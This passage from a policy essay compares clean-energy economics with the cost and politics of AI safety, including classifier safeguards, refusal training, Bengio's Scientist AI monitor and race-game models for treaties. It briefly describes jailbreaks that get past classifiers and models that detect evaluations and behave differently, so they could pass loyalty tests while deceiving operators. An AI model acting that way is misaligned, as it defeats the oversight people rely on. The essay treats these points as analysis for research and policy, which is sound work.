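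York's data end before solar power became cheap, and most of the clean electricity in them came from dams and nuclear plants. Governments often built those because they wanted more power of every kind, so the low figure may have little bearing on a solar farm that undercuts a nearby coal plant. A solar farm buys no fuel, so it can sell at almost any price, and the coal plant has to cut its output when the sun shines. York's result is a good reason not to assume that each new unit of clean power replaces a unit of coal, but it is a poor forecast for the 2020s.

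Electrification also raises the amount of clean power the world needs. If total energy use stayed constant, raising electricity's share from 23% to 35% in nine years would require electricity supply to grow by almost 5% a year. Clean sources supplied about 41% of the world's electricity in 2024, so they would have to grow by almost 12% a year at first to meet all the new demand without coal and gas plants burning more. Fossil fuel use would then fall as electricity replaced the fuel burned in cars and boilers.

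### Cheaper oil for everyone else

Fossil fuel owners lose assets when customers switch to clean energy, which gives them a reason to resist limits on fossil fuels. But even if they had no political influence, people might still burn a lot of fossil fuel after a cheap substitute became available, because the fuel would get cheaper too.

Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day at $80 a barrel. For every dollar the price falls, buyers want a million barrels more and producers pump a million fewer. Some countries then switch to electric cars and need 20 million fewer barrels a day. The price falls to $70, at which the remaining buyers use 10 million barrels more than they would at $80, so world consumption falls by only 10 million.

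The result depends on how much producers cut output when the price falls. If they cut only a quarter of a million barrels for each dollar the price drops, the price falls to $64 and consumption falls by just 4 million barrels. Gulf producers may respond more like this, because their oil costs so little to extract that they still profit at much lower prices.

If producers agreed to pump less oil, the price would rise and discourage buyers everywhere. Building substitutes can't raise the price in this way, but cheap technology does spread to other countries. A carbon tax in Europe only makes petrol cheaper for a driver in Lagos, while a cheap electric car gives that driver a reason to stop buying it, so other buyers use up less of the fuel that Europe saves.

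### Selling before the market shrinks

In 2008 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a related problem, which he called the *green paradox*. Owners of oil or coal who expect demand to fall may sell sooner, so the prospect of clean energy could raise emissions for a while.

Suppose many competing owners have 100 barrels of oil between them, and each barrel costs $30 to extract. They can sell now or later, and money earned now grows by 25% in the meantime. In each period, buyers want 100 barrels minus one for every dollar of the price.

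Without a substitute, the owners sell 52 barrels now at $48 and 48 barrels later at $52. The profit on a barrel sold now is about $18, which grows with interest to $22, the same as the profit on a barrel sold later, so no owner gains by changing plans. If they learn that electric cars will reduce what later buyers will pay by $20, selling later becomes less profitable. They sell more now, and today's price falls until the two profits, after interest, are equal again.

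| What owners expect | Barrels sold now | Barrels sold later | Left in the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 52 | 48 | 0 |
| Later buyers will pay $20 less | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Nobody will pay more than $30 later | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Buyers pay $30 less both now and later | 40 | 40 | 20 |

In the second row, the substitute makes emissions happen sooner but doesn't reduce the total. In the third, it keeps 30 barrels in the ground, but owners still sell more today. In the last row, the substitute is already cheap, and owners sell less from the start. So the green paradox mainly concerns technology that people expect but can't yet buy, which makes it a weaker objection to solar power in the 2020s than it was in 2008.

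The evidence that fossil fuel owners sell faster when they expect future restrictions is mixed. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2014) studied a 1990 US law whose limits on sulphur pollution from power plants took effect several years later. Coal prices fell before then, as the theory predicts. Coal use may have risen a little, but plants did not burn more high-sulphur coal, whose owners had the most reason to sell quickly. Lemoine (2017) found that coal prices rose when a climate bill collapsed in the US Senate in 2010, and concluded that the prospect of the law had been raising emissions.

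Other research suggests that owners can't speed up their sales much. Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018) found that output from existing oil wells in Texas hardly responds to prices, because it depends on the pressure underground. Drilling does respond, but an investor who expects demand to collapse has less reason to drill. Coal is so plentiful that its price usually stays close to the cost of mining it, so its owners have little future profit to protect by selling early. In simulations by Bauer and colleagues (2018), investors who expected strict climate policy stopped building coal plants years ahead, and this outweighed any rush to sell.

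The green paradox therefore seems real but small. It may matter more for politics, because a government that depends on oil revenue has the same incentives as the owners in the example. If it believes its customers will soon stop buying oil, promising to sell less now means giving up sales it can't make later.

### Sectors where the substitute is still expensive

States have tended to accept stricter international rules on ships, planes and steel, which lack cheap clean substitutes, than on power stations, which have them. If cheap substitutes made restraint easier to agree on, we would expect the opposite.

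| Sector | Main low-carbon option | Cost compared with fossil fuel | International rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Solar and wind with batteries | Usually lower for new plants | General wording from 2021 and 2023 |
| Shipping | Ammonia or methanol made with clean power | Several times higher | Binding fuel standard drafted, vote postponed |
| Aviation | Fuel from waste oils or clean power | Two to five times higher | Airlines pay to offset growth in emissions |
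| Steel | Iron made with hydrogen | Higher | None worldwide |

Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, approved a draft plan in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. It would limit the greenhouse gases a large ship releases per unit of energy it uses, and tighten the limits each year. The owner of a ship that exceeded them would pay $100 or $380 for each excess tonne, depending on how far over the ship was. A fund would use the money partly to reward ships that ran on clean fuel. No climate treaty has put a price like this on coal power.

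Shipping has several advantages that don't depend on cheap fuel. A port can inspect any ship that calls there, so an owner can't escape the rules by registering the ship in another country. Every competitor faces the same extra cost and can pass it on, and the cost to customers is small. If a container of 5,000 pairs of shoes costs $3,000 to ship, including $1,000 for fuel, tripling the price of fuel would add 40 cents to each pair. The IMO can also decide by vote, so a few opponents can't block a measure.

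The opponents still stopped members from adopting the plan at their October 2025 meeting. The United States threatened countries that supported it with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees, and members voted 57 to 49 for a one-year delay proposed by Saudi Arabia. Cheap ammonia would have made the plan less costly for shipowners, but it would not have made the plan more attractive to countries that sell oil.

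Cheap substitutes seem to change what companies build much more than what governments are willing to forbid. In power, companies have installed hundreds of gigawatts of clean capacity a year, although governments have agreed to very little restraint on fossil fuels. Companies build less where clean options are still expensive. In 2025 the steelmaker ArcelorMittal gave up plans for lower-carbon plants at two German sites, even though the government had offered €1.3 billion in subsidies. Low-carbon fuels still make up less than 1% of the fuel airlines burn.

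### New quarrels over who sells and who pays

Cheap clean technology also created new disputes, because most of it comes from China. In 2024, the United States put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars and the EU added duties of up to about 35%. Chinese experts call this a double standard, since the same governments urge others to move faster. *COP31 draft sidesteps fossil fuels as climate finance divides persist* (Deng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, cites a Chinese study estimating that China's solar industry saved buyers worldwide $175 billion on panels between 2011 and 2025.

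Tariffs do less harm to some technologies than to others. The solar farm in the earlier example costs $667 per kilowatt to install and produces power at $41 per MWh. If the panels account for $100 of that $667, a 100% tariff on them would raise the cost of power to about $46 per MWh, because the rest is spent on land, labour and other equipment. The same tariff on an electric car would double its import price.

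Governments that impose tariffs want to protect jobs and avoid depending on one supplier. Tariffs may also protect support for climate policy, if voters tolerate clean energy partly because it employs people nearby. That argument has some force where domestic industries decide climate politics, but tariffs also make drivers pay more for electric cars.

The EU's border carbon charge causes a different dispute. Importers of steel, cement and a few other goods must pay roughly what a European producer would pay for the same emissions, and the EU is phasing this in between 2026 and 2034. Once it is fully phased in, at a carbon price of €75 per tonne, an importer would owe €150 for a tonne of steel whose production released two tonnes of carbon dioxide, minus any carbon price already paid in the country where it was made. The charge is meant to stop factories from moving to countries with looser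 rules, and it gives other governments a reason to tax carbon and keep the money themselves.

Many developing countries regard the charge as a trade barrier. Deng cites a 2021 study by the UN's trade and development agency, which found that such a charge would shift exports from developing to developed countries because developed countries tend to have cleaner factories. Chatterjee and Kung list the charge among the grievances that developing countries raised over the Antalya pact. China and Australia declared during COP31 that climate measures should not be disguised restrictions on trade. The parties had already agreed at COP30 to hold a three-year dialogue on trade, according to C2ES (2026), a climate policy institute.

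Europe needs a border charge for steel because clean steel costs more than dirty steel. If clean steel becomes cheap, the argument over the border charge may fade, but governments will probably then argue about which country makes the steel. Europe already taxes Chinese electric cars because they cost less than European ones.

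## What a cheap, safe substitute would be in AI, and what safety costs now

Solar power was an obvious substitute for coal power because both produce electricity, but the substitute in AI is less obvious. The most capable general-purpose models, called *frontier* systems, could help criminals build weapons or act against the wishes of the people running them. A substitute would have to provide most of these systems' benefits with less of the danger.

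One possible substitute is the same frontier AI system with safeguards added, like a coal plant fitted with a filter that removes sulphur. Another is a different kind of system that is less dangerous by design, which is closer to replacing the coal plant with solar panels.

Companies already sell frontier systems with safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run *classifiers*, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. These safeguards work best when the model stays on the company's computers. Some companies publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifiers or retrain it to stop refusing.

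### Systems that do less

Narrow tools are one kind of system with less danger built in. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules, and it can't plan a cyberattack or deceive its users. Such tools are valuable, but each replaces only a small part of what a frontier system does. They can also still do harm, since a tool that helps design a medicine may also help design a toxin. More than 150 scientists have signed commitments on the safe use of AI in synthetic biology.

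The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more general alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Leading companies are building *agents*, systems that plan and act to reach goals. The proposed *Scientist AI* would have no goals and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. It could help human researchers, or check what the companies' agents are about to do.

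Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe three stages:

- **Labelling.** The system turns a sentence such as "this drug works" into "this author claimed that this drug works". It then has to explain why someone wrote the sentence, instead of learning to repeat it.
- **Predicting.** It learns to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data. Training never rewards it for what happens after people hear its answers, because a system rewarded for results might learn to manipulate people to get them.
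- **Releasing.** Separate program code asks the predictor how likely a specified harm is if an answer goes out, and how likely if it doesn't. If the limit is a doubling of the odds, the code withholds an answer that would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.5%.

They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors found among untrained ones of similar accuracy, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

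Those numbers are invented. Bengio and colleagues did not measure the real values of R and C, but they argue that both are small. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many false answers that all fit together, and C to be small because training gives the system no reason to look for such answers. The proof is a few lines of algebra once C has a limit, so the argument depends on whether real training behaves as they expect. They concede that the network could still contain beliefs it can't put into words, which their checks would miss.

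The design is far from a working product, and its labelling stage is a list of requirements with no finished algorithm. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, started with $40 million from donors and plans to show its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In September 2026, it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026), a small example of governments sharing the cost of research on a substitute.

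Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' agents and block harmful actions, so at first it will be one more safeguard on frontier systems. Unlike a solar panel, which can't be turned into a coal plant, it could also become part of something more dangerous. Someone could use a good predictor to find the action most likely to achieve a goal, have a program carry out that action, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't cover agents built this way.

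### What counts as a cost

*Safety cost* is what a developer or state gives up by using a safer AI system. The safer model may solve fewer problems. Safeguards can also require more computing, which makes each answer more expensive, and testing or redesigning a model takes time. Researchers often call this the alignment tax or safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with first studying it in 2021.

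Some definitions of the safety tax prejudge its size. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which proposes a training method meant to avoid the tax, counts only an actual drop in reasoning performance, so the tax can be zero. That definition seems better, because only experiments can show whether safety training has to reduce performance.

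Some safety work pays for itself. A model that follows instructions reliably is safer and easier to sell, so developers train for reliability without any government asking them to.

### Checking questions and answers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the running cost of its classifiers. The classifiers are meant to stop *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to give dangerous help it would normally refuse, especially with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

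*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that adding the first classifiers to an unguarded model cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later version that adds only about 1% to computing. Anthropic first tried a classifier that reads each question together with its answer. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but took 50% more computing. The company then added a first check that needs very little extra computing, because it reuses calculations the model already makes while answering, and sent only suspicious exchanges on to the larger classifier. If the larger classifier uses half as much computing as the answer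 but runs on only 2% of exchanges, it adds 1% to the total.

In a month of real use, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break it and found one serious weakness, but no trick that worked across many questions. The two computing figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 1% applies to Claude Opus 4.0, which Anthropic released after it measured the first version. Still, the extra computing needed seems to have fallen a great deal within about a year.

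Some jailbreaks also make the model less useful to the attacker, lowering its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, from 74% to as low as 32%.

### Training a model to refuse

Safety training can reduce a model's abilities much more. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues studied s1.1-32B, a small open *reasoning model*, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, then measured its accuracy on three maths and science tests and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

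They tried two sets of examples, one with a short, fixed thought before each refusal and one in which the model reasoned at length before refusing.

| Stage of training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on long, reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

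The short refusals stopped almost all harmful answers but erased everything the model had gained from reasoning training. The long ones preserved most of its ability and stopped about half of the harmful answers. The table also shows that reasoning training had made the model much less safe, so a developer may have to give up some ability to make the model safe again after each improvement.

A large company would probably do better than this, because Huang and colleagues used a crude method. They added a small set of refusals after all the other training, which took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. Other researchers have reduced the loss by using shorter reasoning in the examples or by leaving unchanged the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning. The 2025 survey finds that such methods help but a slight loss remains. The researchers who made the long-refusal examples reported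 that accuracy rose on some tests, but Huang and colleagues could not reproduce this.

The harm they measure is also far less serious than a catastrophe. Their example is a request for a swear word in Spanish.

### Removing a skill

Classifiers can't protect a model that anyone can download, so a developer that publishes its weights needs a safeguard inside the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of the removal frank and unusual for a model launch.

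The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. A criminal who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor.

The model remains strong at ordinary programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of realistic programming tasks, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. We would need scores for the same model with the hacking material left in to know how much removing it reduced general ability. The removal certainly made the model less useful to security teams, who use hacking skills to find flaws in their own software.

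### Preventing loss of control

The cost figures from Anthropic, Huang and colleagues, and Moonshot all cover protection against *misuse*, in which a person asks a model for something harmful. The cost of preventing *loss of control*, in which a system pursues goals that nobody gave it, could be very different. A classifier that detects dangerous questions won't help if an agent deceives its operators while doing a harmless task.

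It is also harder to tell whether spending on a model's loyalty has worked. Anthropic could test its classifiers by inviting people to attack them and counting how often they succeeded. But Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect when someone is evaluating them and change their behaviour, so a model might pass a test of its loyalty and still be dangerous.

Scientist AI is a predictor meant to prevent loss of control, and its designers expect it to be cheap. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety", because the honesty that makes the predictor accurate also makes deception unlikely. This conclusion comes from a proof, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test the proof's assumptions.

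Even if LawZero is right about accuracy, the design has other drawbacks. Before releasing an answer, the system has to forecast the chance of harm with and without that answer, which takes extra computing. The ban on rewarding the predictor for results would also rule out much of what companies now do to improve their models. Moonshot, for example, credits K3.1 Pro's gains to *reinforcement learning* across hundreds of subject areas, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

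Scientist AI's largest drawback may be that customers can do less with it. A company that wants finished software has limited use for a system that predicts whether software will work. The company could build an agent around the predictor, but then the safety guarantee would no longer cover the whole system. The size of this commercial disadvantage depends on how much people would pay for good advice compared with finished work, and LawZero won't find that out until it has a product to sell.

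### How AI differs from electricity

A factory runs equally well on electricity from coal or the sun. If a solar farm produces too little, its owner can add panels and batteries at a cost that is easy to work out. The user of a weaker AI model can sometimes make up for its weakness by running it more often. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, and the user can recognise a correct answer, at least one of two independent attempts will succeed 84% of the time. But if the problem is beyond the model's ability, more attempts won't help.

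The harm from coal is also an unwanted by-product, and a power company would happily sell the same electricity without the carbon dioxide. Some states, however, want AI for its ability to break into foreign networks, so a model with weaker hacking skills would not meet their need, however cheap it was.

Analysts can compare power plants in dollars per megawatt-hour and tonnes of carbon dioxide, but AI safety has no agreed unit. Even within a single experiment, the trade-off between safety and capability can vary by model. Huang and colleagues tested the long, reasoned refusals on three models. For every ten percentage points of harmful answers prevented, s1.1-32B lost 2.4 points on GPQA and a model from DeepSeek lost 1.2. The third, LIMO32B, lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers. These results cannot be compared with Anthropic's 1% or Moonshot's 9.5 points, which concern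 different dangers.

Solar power overtook fossil power because its cost fell steeply and the cost of fossil power did not. In AI, the dangerous systems are getting cheaper too. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, 18 times as fast as the cost of lithium batteries. A score of 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents per question less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall of five- to tenfold a year, which is still far faster than any fall in energy costs.

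Better chips and methods make models cheaper to run with or without safeguards. Suppose an answer costs 10 cents without classifiers and 12.4 cents with them, roughly the overhead of Anthropic's first version. If costs fall 13-fold in a year, the same answer will cost 0.77 cents without classifiers and 0.95 cents with them. A user with a fixed number of questions will hardly notice the difference, but a developer that uses every chip it can get will still lose about a fifth of its output to the classifiers.

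At the same rate of decline, 13-fold a year, prices fall enough in a month to cancel a 23.7% overhead, and in a day or two to cancel 1%. If cost were all that mattered, a developer using Anthropic's first classifiers would therefore be about a month behind an equally good rival without them. How much a month matters depends on how closely the two are competing.

Falling prices also put dangerous abilities within reach of more people. If a harmful task needs $1 million of computing today, it would need $77,000 in a year and about $6,000 in two at the average rate Roodman and Bye measured for maths, science and games. Applying that rate to weapons or hacking is a guess, and they find that the decline for any given level of performance slows after two years to about fivefold a year, which is still fast. By contrast, coal plants stayed expensive, which left governments with a few thousand large,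 immovable sites to regulate.

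## Must AI agreements wait until safety is cheap?

A government that put off climate policy for twenty years could still buy cheap solar panels afterward, but a state that waits for AI safety to become cheap may not get the chance to use it. Dangerous systems are becoming cheaper too, and a state that loses control of one may never regain it.

Some people who work on AI policy want to first make safety so cheap that nobody has a reason to refuse it. Others want states to agree on limits now, partly because limits would give companies a reason to develop safer systems. Researchers who model technology races worry that rivals might keep racing even if safety cost very little.

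### Make safety cheap first

In a 2019 talk, the AI researcher Paul Christiano discussed the alignment tax, another name for safety cost. If the tax is zero, everyone can build the safer system, but if it is high, developers who refuse to accept it get ahead. He described two remedies, persuading developers to accept the tax and doing research to lower it.

Safety research can proceed without an international agreement. A technique that one laboratory publishes lowers the cost of safety for every developer, including those in countries that would never sign a treaty, much as German subsidies made solar panels cheaper everywhere. It also reduces the burden that a later treaty would impose. Anthropic cut the extra computing its classifiers need from about 24% to 1% in roughly a year, so a rule requiring such classifiers would now meet less resistance.

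In 2022, Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues proposed a broader version, which they called *differential technology development*. Governments and funders would speed up technologies that reduce risk, including low-risk substitutes, and delay those that increase it. They make the climate comparison themselves, noting that governments favored low-emission technologies. The example supports their claim that governments can influence which technology arrives first. It is weaker evidence that restraint will follow, since states built solar farms without agreeing to give up coal.

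Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how competition could spread safe practices once someone has developed them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. After a few such messages, he reports, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and offers it as a counterweight to commercial pressure.

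The best objection is that the performance loss from safety measures may become small only for systems that are already out of date. Suppose that making a new AI system safe reduces its performance by 30% at first, and that research halves this loss every year. After five years the loss is about 1%. But if a more capable generation arrives each year and the old safeguards don't work on it, the loss at the frontier goes back to 30% each time. Something like this has happened on a small scale. Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training had undone much of a model's earlier safety.

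Amodei now accepts part of this objection, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that investing in prevention is no longer enough and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up.

Those who would start with research can reply that any treaty will eventually need the same techniques, because states won't give up advanced AI for ever. That seems right, and it is a good reason to fund the research now, but it leaves open who will pause frontier AI development until the techniques are ready.

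### Agree first

The most detailed proposal for stopping first comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about *superintelligence*, meaning AI systems more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspection is central to the plan because the members don't trust each other.

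The ban on research is there because a limit on the size of training runs weakens whenever someone finds a way to get the same result from a smaller run, and inspectors can't count such methods as they can count chips.

The draft would let people keep using current AI applications that are safe. Today's AI is in effect the substitute, and it is already cheap and getting cheaper, so a member would give up mainly what the next systems could do. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

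*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a milder, conditional treaty. Training runs that use more than a set amount of computing would need strict oversight, including audits of the model and the developer's security. An international network of government safety institutes could pause a project if it judged the risk unacceptable. A state that thinks the danger is exaggerated might still sign, because it would expect the network never to order a pause.

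Some of the demand for an agreement comes from inside the companies. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself.

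The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for reaching an agreement before cheap substitutes exist, although none of these proposals depends on it. Chemical companies had stopped looking for CFC substitutes around 1981 because they saw no market for them, but research more than doubled after states signed. AI companies are in a similar position today, since customers pay for a model that follows instructions but few would pay extra for proof that it isn't hiding its intentions. If states banned the most capable systems unless a developer could provide that proof, the first developer to do so would have the market to itself.

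But the 1987 Montreal Protocol began with an easy step, and states tightened it as substitutes improved. The conditional treaty follows that sequence more closely than the MIRI draft, which would require its hardest step at the start.

Chemists also had known compounds to work on, but nobody knows whether a reliable way to prevent loss of control of AI exists at a price states would accept. If research fails, members would have to extend a temporary halt indefinitely, while the benefits they were giving up grew and the equipment needed to cheat got cheaper.

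Supporters of a treaty have a strong reply, which is that a state waiting for cheap safety will never restrain itself if safety never becomes cheap. If research fails to make safety cheap, an agreement will be harder to keep but also more necessary.

Amodei objects to a pause on other grounds, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the benefits of AI are large. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States can't slow down for long enough by itself. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then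 negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

The two disagree mainly about how hard the technical problem is. If one or two years of extra work would solve it, a country with a small lead can do that work alone without falling behind, but no lead is long enough if it takes ten years.

### Why cheap safety may not slow a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a simple model of an AI race in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful system. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Complete safety uses up one unit of capability. The team with the most capability left after subtracting what its precautions use up wins. If the winner's level of care is 0.4, its system has a 40% chance of being safe and otherwise causes a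 disaster for everyone.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is *enmity*, or how much the team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a care level of 0.6, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.4. Winning that way is worth about 0.4 to it, compared with 0.3 if it lets the leader win, so the leader has to be less careful. If the leader chooses 0.4, the other team would have to go below 0.2 to win. It would then get about 0.2 whether it won or lost, so it has no reason to try. The leader therefore chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

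In general, the leader's level of care is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If complete safety costs *t* units of capability instead of one, the same reasoning gives

care = lead ÷ (*e* × *t*).

The table shows the chance of disaster as safety gets cheaper.

| Cost of complete safety, *t* | Clear lead (0.2), *e* = 0.5 | Close race (0.02), *e* = 0.5 | Close race (0.02), *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
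| 1 | 60% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 92% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.04 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

In this model, cheaper safety always reduces the danger, so the model doesn't show that safety research is pointless. But halving the cost removes two thirds of the danger when one team has a clear lead, and almost none when the teams are close. In a close race between bitter enemies, there is still an even chance of disaster after the cost falls to a twenty-fifth of its original level.

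The numbers are extreme because, in the model, the winner takes everything and even the smallest lead is decisive. Real AI companies share a market, and a company a month behind still has customers. The model fits better if one system could give its owner a lasting military advantage, which governments seem to fear.

#### When partly safe is worse

Making a technology safer can even increase the danger if it leads states to use it when they otherwise would not have. Suppose that each of two rival states could deploy a powerful AI system early. A state that does so gains an advantage worth 10, but each state would lose 100 in a disaster.

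| Chance that one early system causes a disaster | What each state does | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Waits, since it expects to lose more than 10 | 0% |
| 5% | Deploys, since it expects to lose at most 5 | about 10% |
| 0.1% | Deploys | 0.2% |

Research that cuts each system's risk from 20% to 5% makes the world more dangerous, but further research makes it safe again. Similarly, in the ten-state game, the world became worse off when the cost of a climate technology fell from 6.3 to 1.2, and stayed worse off until the cost dropped below 1.

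This reversal occurs only if states understand the risk and would wait if it were high. AI developers seem to disagree widely about the risk, and a state that wrongly thinks it is only 5% will deploy anyway. In that case, making the technology safer could only help.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, look at which states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If rivals are only moderately hostile, or if the lagging state isn't very capable, it holds off unless it catches up with the leader. Highly hostile rivals can behave differently. This suggests that better relations between the United States and China might improve safety as much as cheaper safeguards would, because they change how much each country would risk to avoid losing.

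#### Subsidies and the price of computing

Governments can also affect a race by changing the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study developers who divide their computing between performance and safety. When the developers are alike, making computing more expensive improves safety only if extra computing raises performance faster than it raises safety. If it raises safety faster, a tax on chips would make everyone less safe.

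Their results on subsidies are less intuitive. A large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as small as a government likes, consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a clear leader can be careful without being overtaken. Subsidising a developer that worries much more about safety than its rivals usually reduces the risk too, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more worried often increases it. A government that wants to back the most responsible company would therefore need to know how much more responsible it is, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate.

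A leading state can also offer technology in return for restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which the state that is behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't making weapons. Such a deal can be self-enforcing. But when the benefit of being first is large, the deal prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow. A state that has almost caught up would probably rather race, and a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

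Rubio's research treaty relied on technology that outsiders couldn't easily copy, but solar panels were easy to copy. The leading AI models are harder to copy as long as their owners keep the weights secret, so access to a safe and capable system could be worth more in a negotiation than cheap solar panels were.

### What a state gives up depends on its rivals

In the ten-state game, each state gains 1 from its own adoption of the clean technology, so it will adopt alone if the technology costs less than 1. The other nine states' choices don't affect this cost, just as a solar farm in Spain produces the same amount of power whether or not Morocco burns coal.

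AI is different because a state that refuses to build the most dangerous systems loses the domestic benefits that safer systems can't provide and also falls behind every rival that builds them. Suppose the loss at home is 0.5, each rival that races ahead adds a loss of 0.3, and each state that holds back still makes all ten states safer by 1. A state that holds back alone loses 0.5 plus nine times 0.3, or 3.2, which is more than the 1 it gains in safety, so it won't hold back. If eight others have already held back, it loses only 0.8, so it joins them without any penalty or reward.

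This arithmetic is almost the same as that for Barrett's ammonia-fueled ship, which nobody wants to adopt first but everyone is happy to adopt once enough others have. An AI treaty could take effect once nine states had signed, and each member would then have an interest in staying. The treaty could survive one member leaving, but if two left, each remaining member would be giving up 1.1 to gain 1, and the treaty would collapse.

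All of this assumes that states only fear falling behind. A state may also want to get ahead, in which case its temptation to race grows with every rival that holds back. If it would gain 0.3 over each of those rivals, what it gives up by holding back stays the same no matter how many of them there are.

| Other states holding back | Given up by a state that fears falling behind | Given up by a state that also wants to get ahead |
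|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

The free-riding problem returns in the right-hand column. Under the same membership test, a stable treaty has three members, who gain 0.4 each, while the seven outsiders gain 3.9 each.

If safe AI improves and the loss at home falls from 0.5 to 0.1, states that only fear each other need seven others to go first instead of eight. States that want to win give up 2.8 instead of 3.2, still far above 1, and their treaty still has three members. For these states to hold back alone, the loss to each rival would also have to fall from 0.3 to less than 0.1, which would require the safer systems to be nearly as good against a rival as they are at home. Even a cheap medical or office assistant that works very well doesn't do that.

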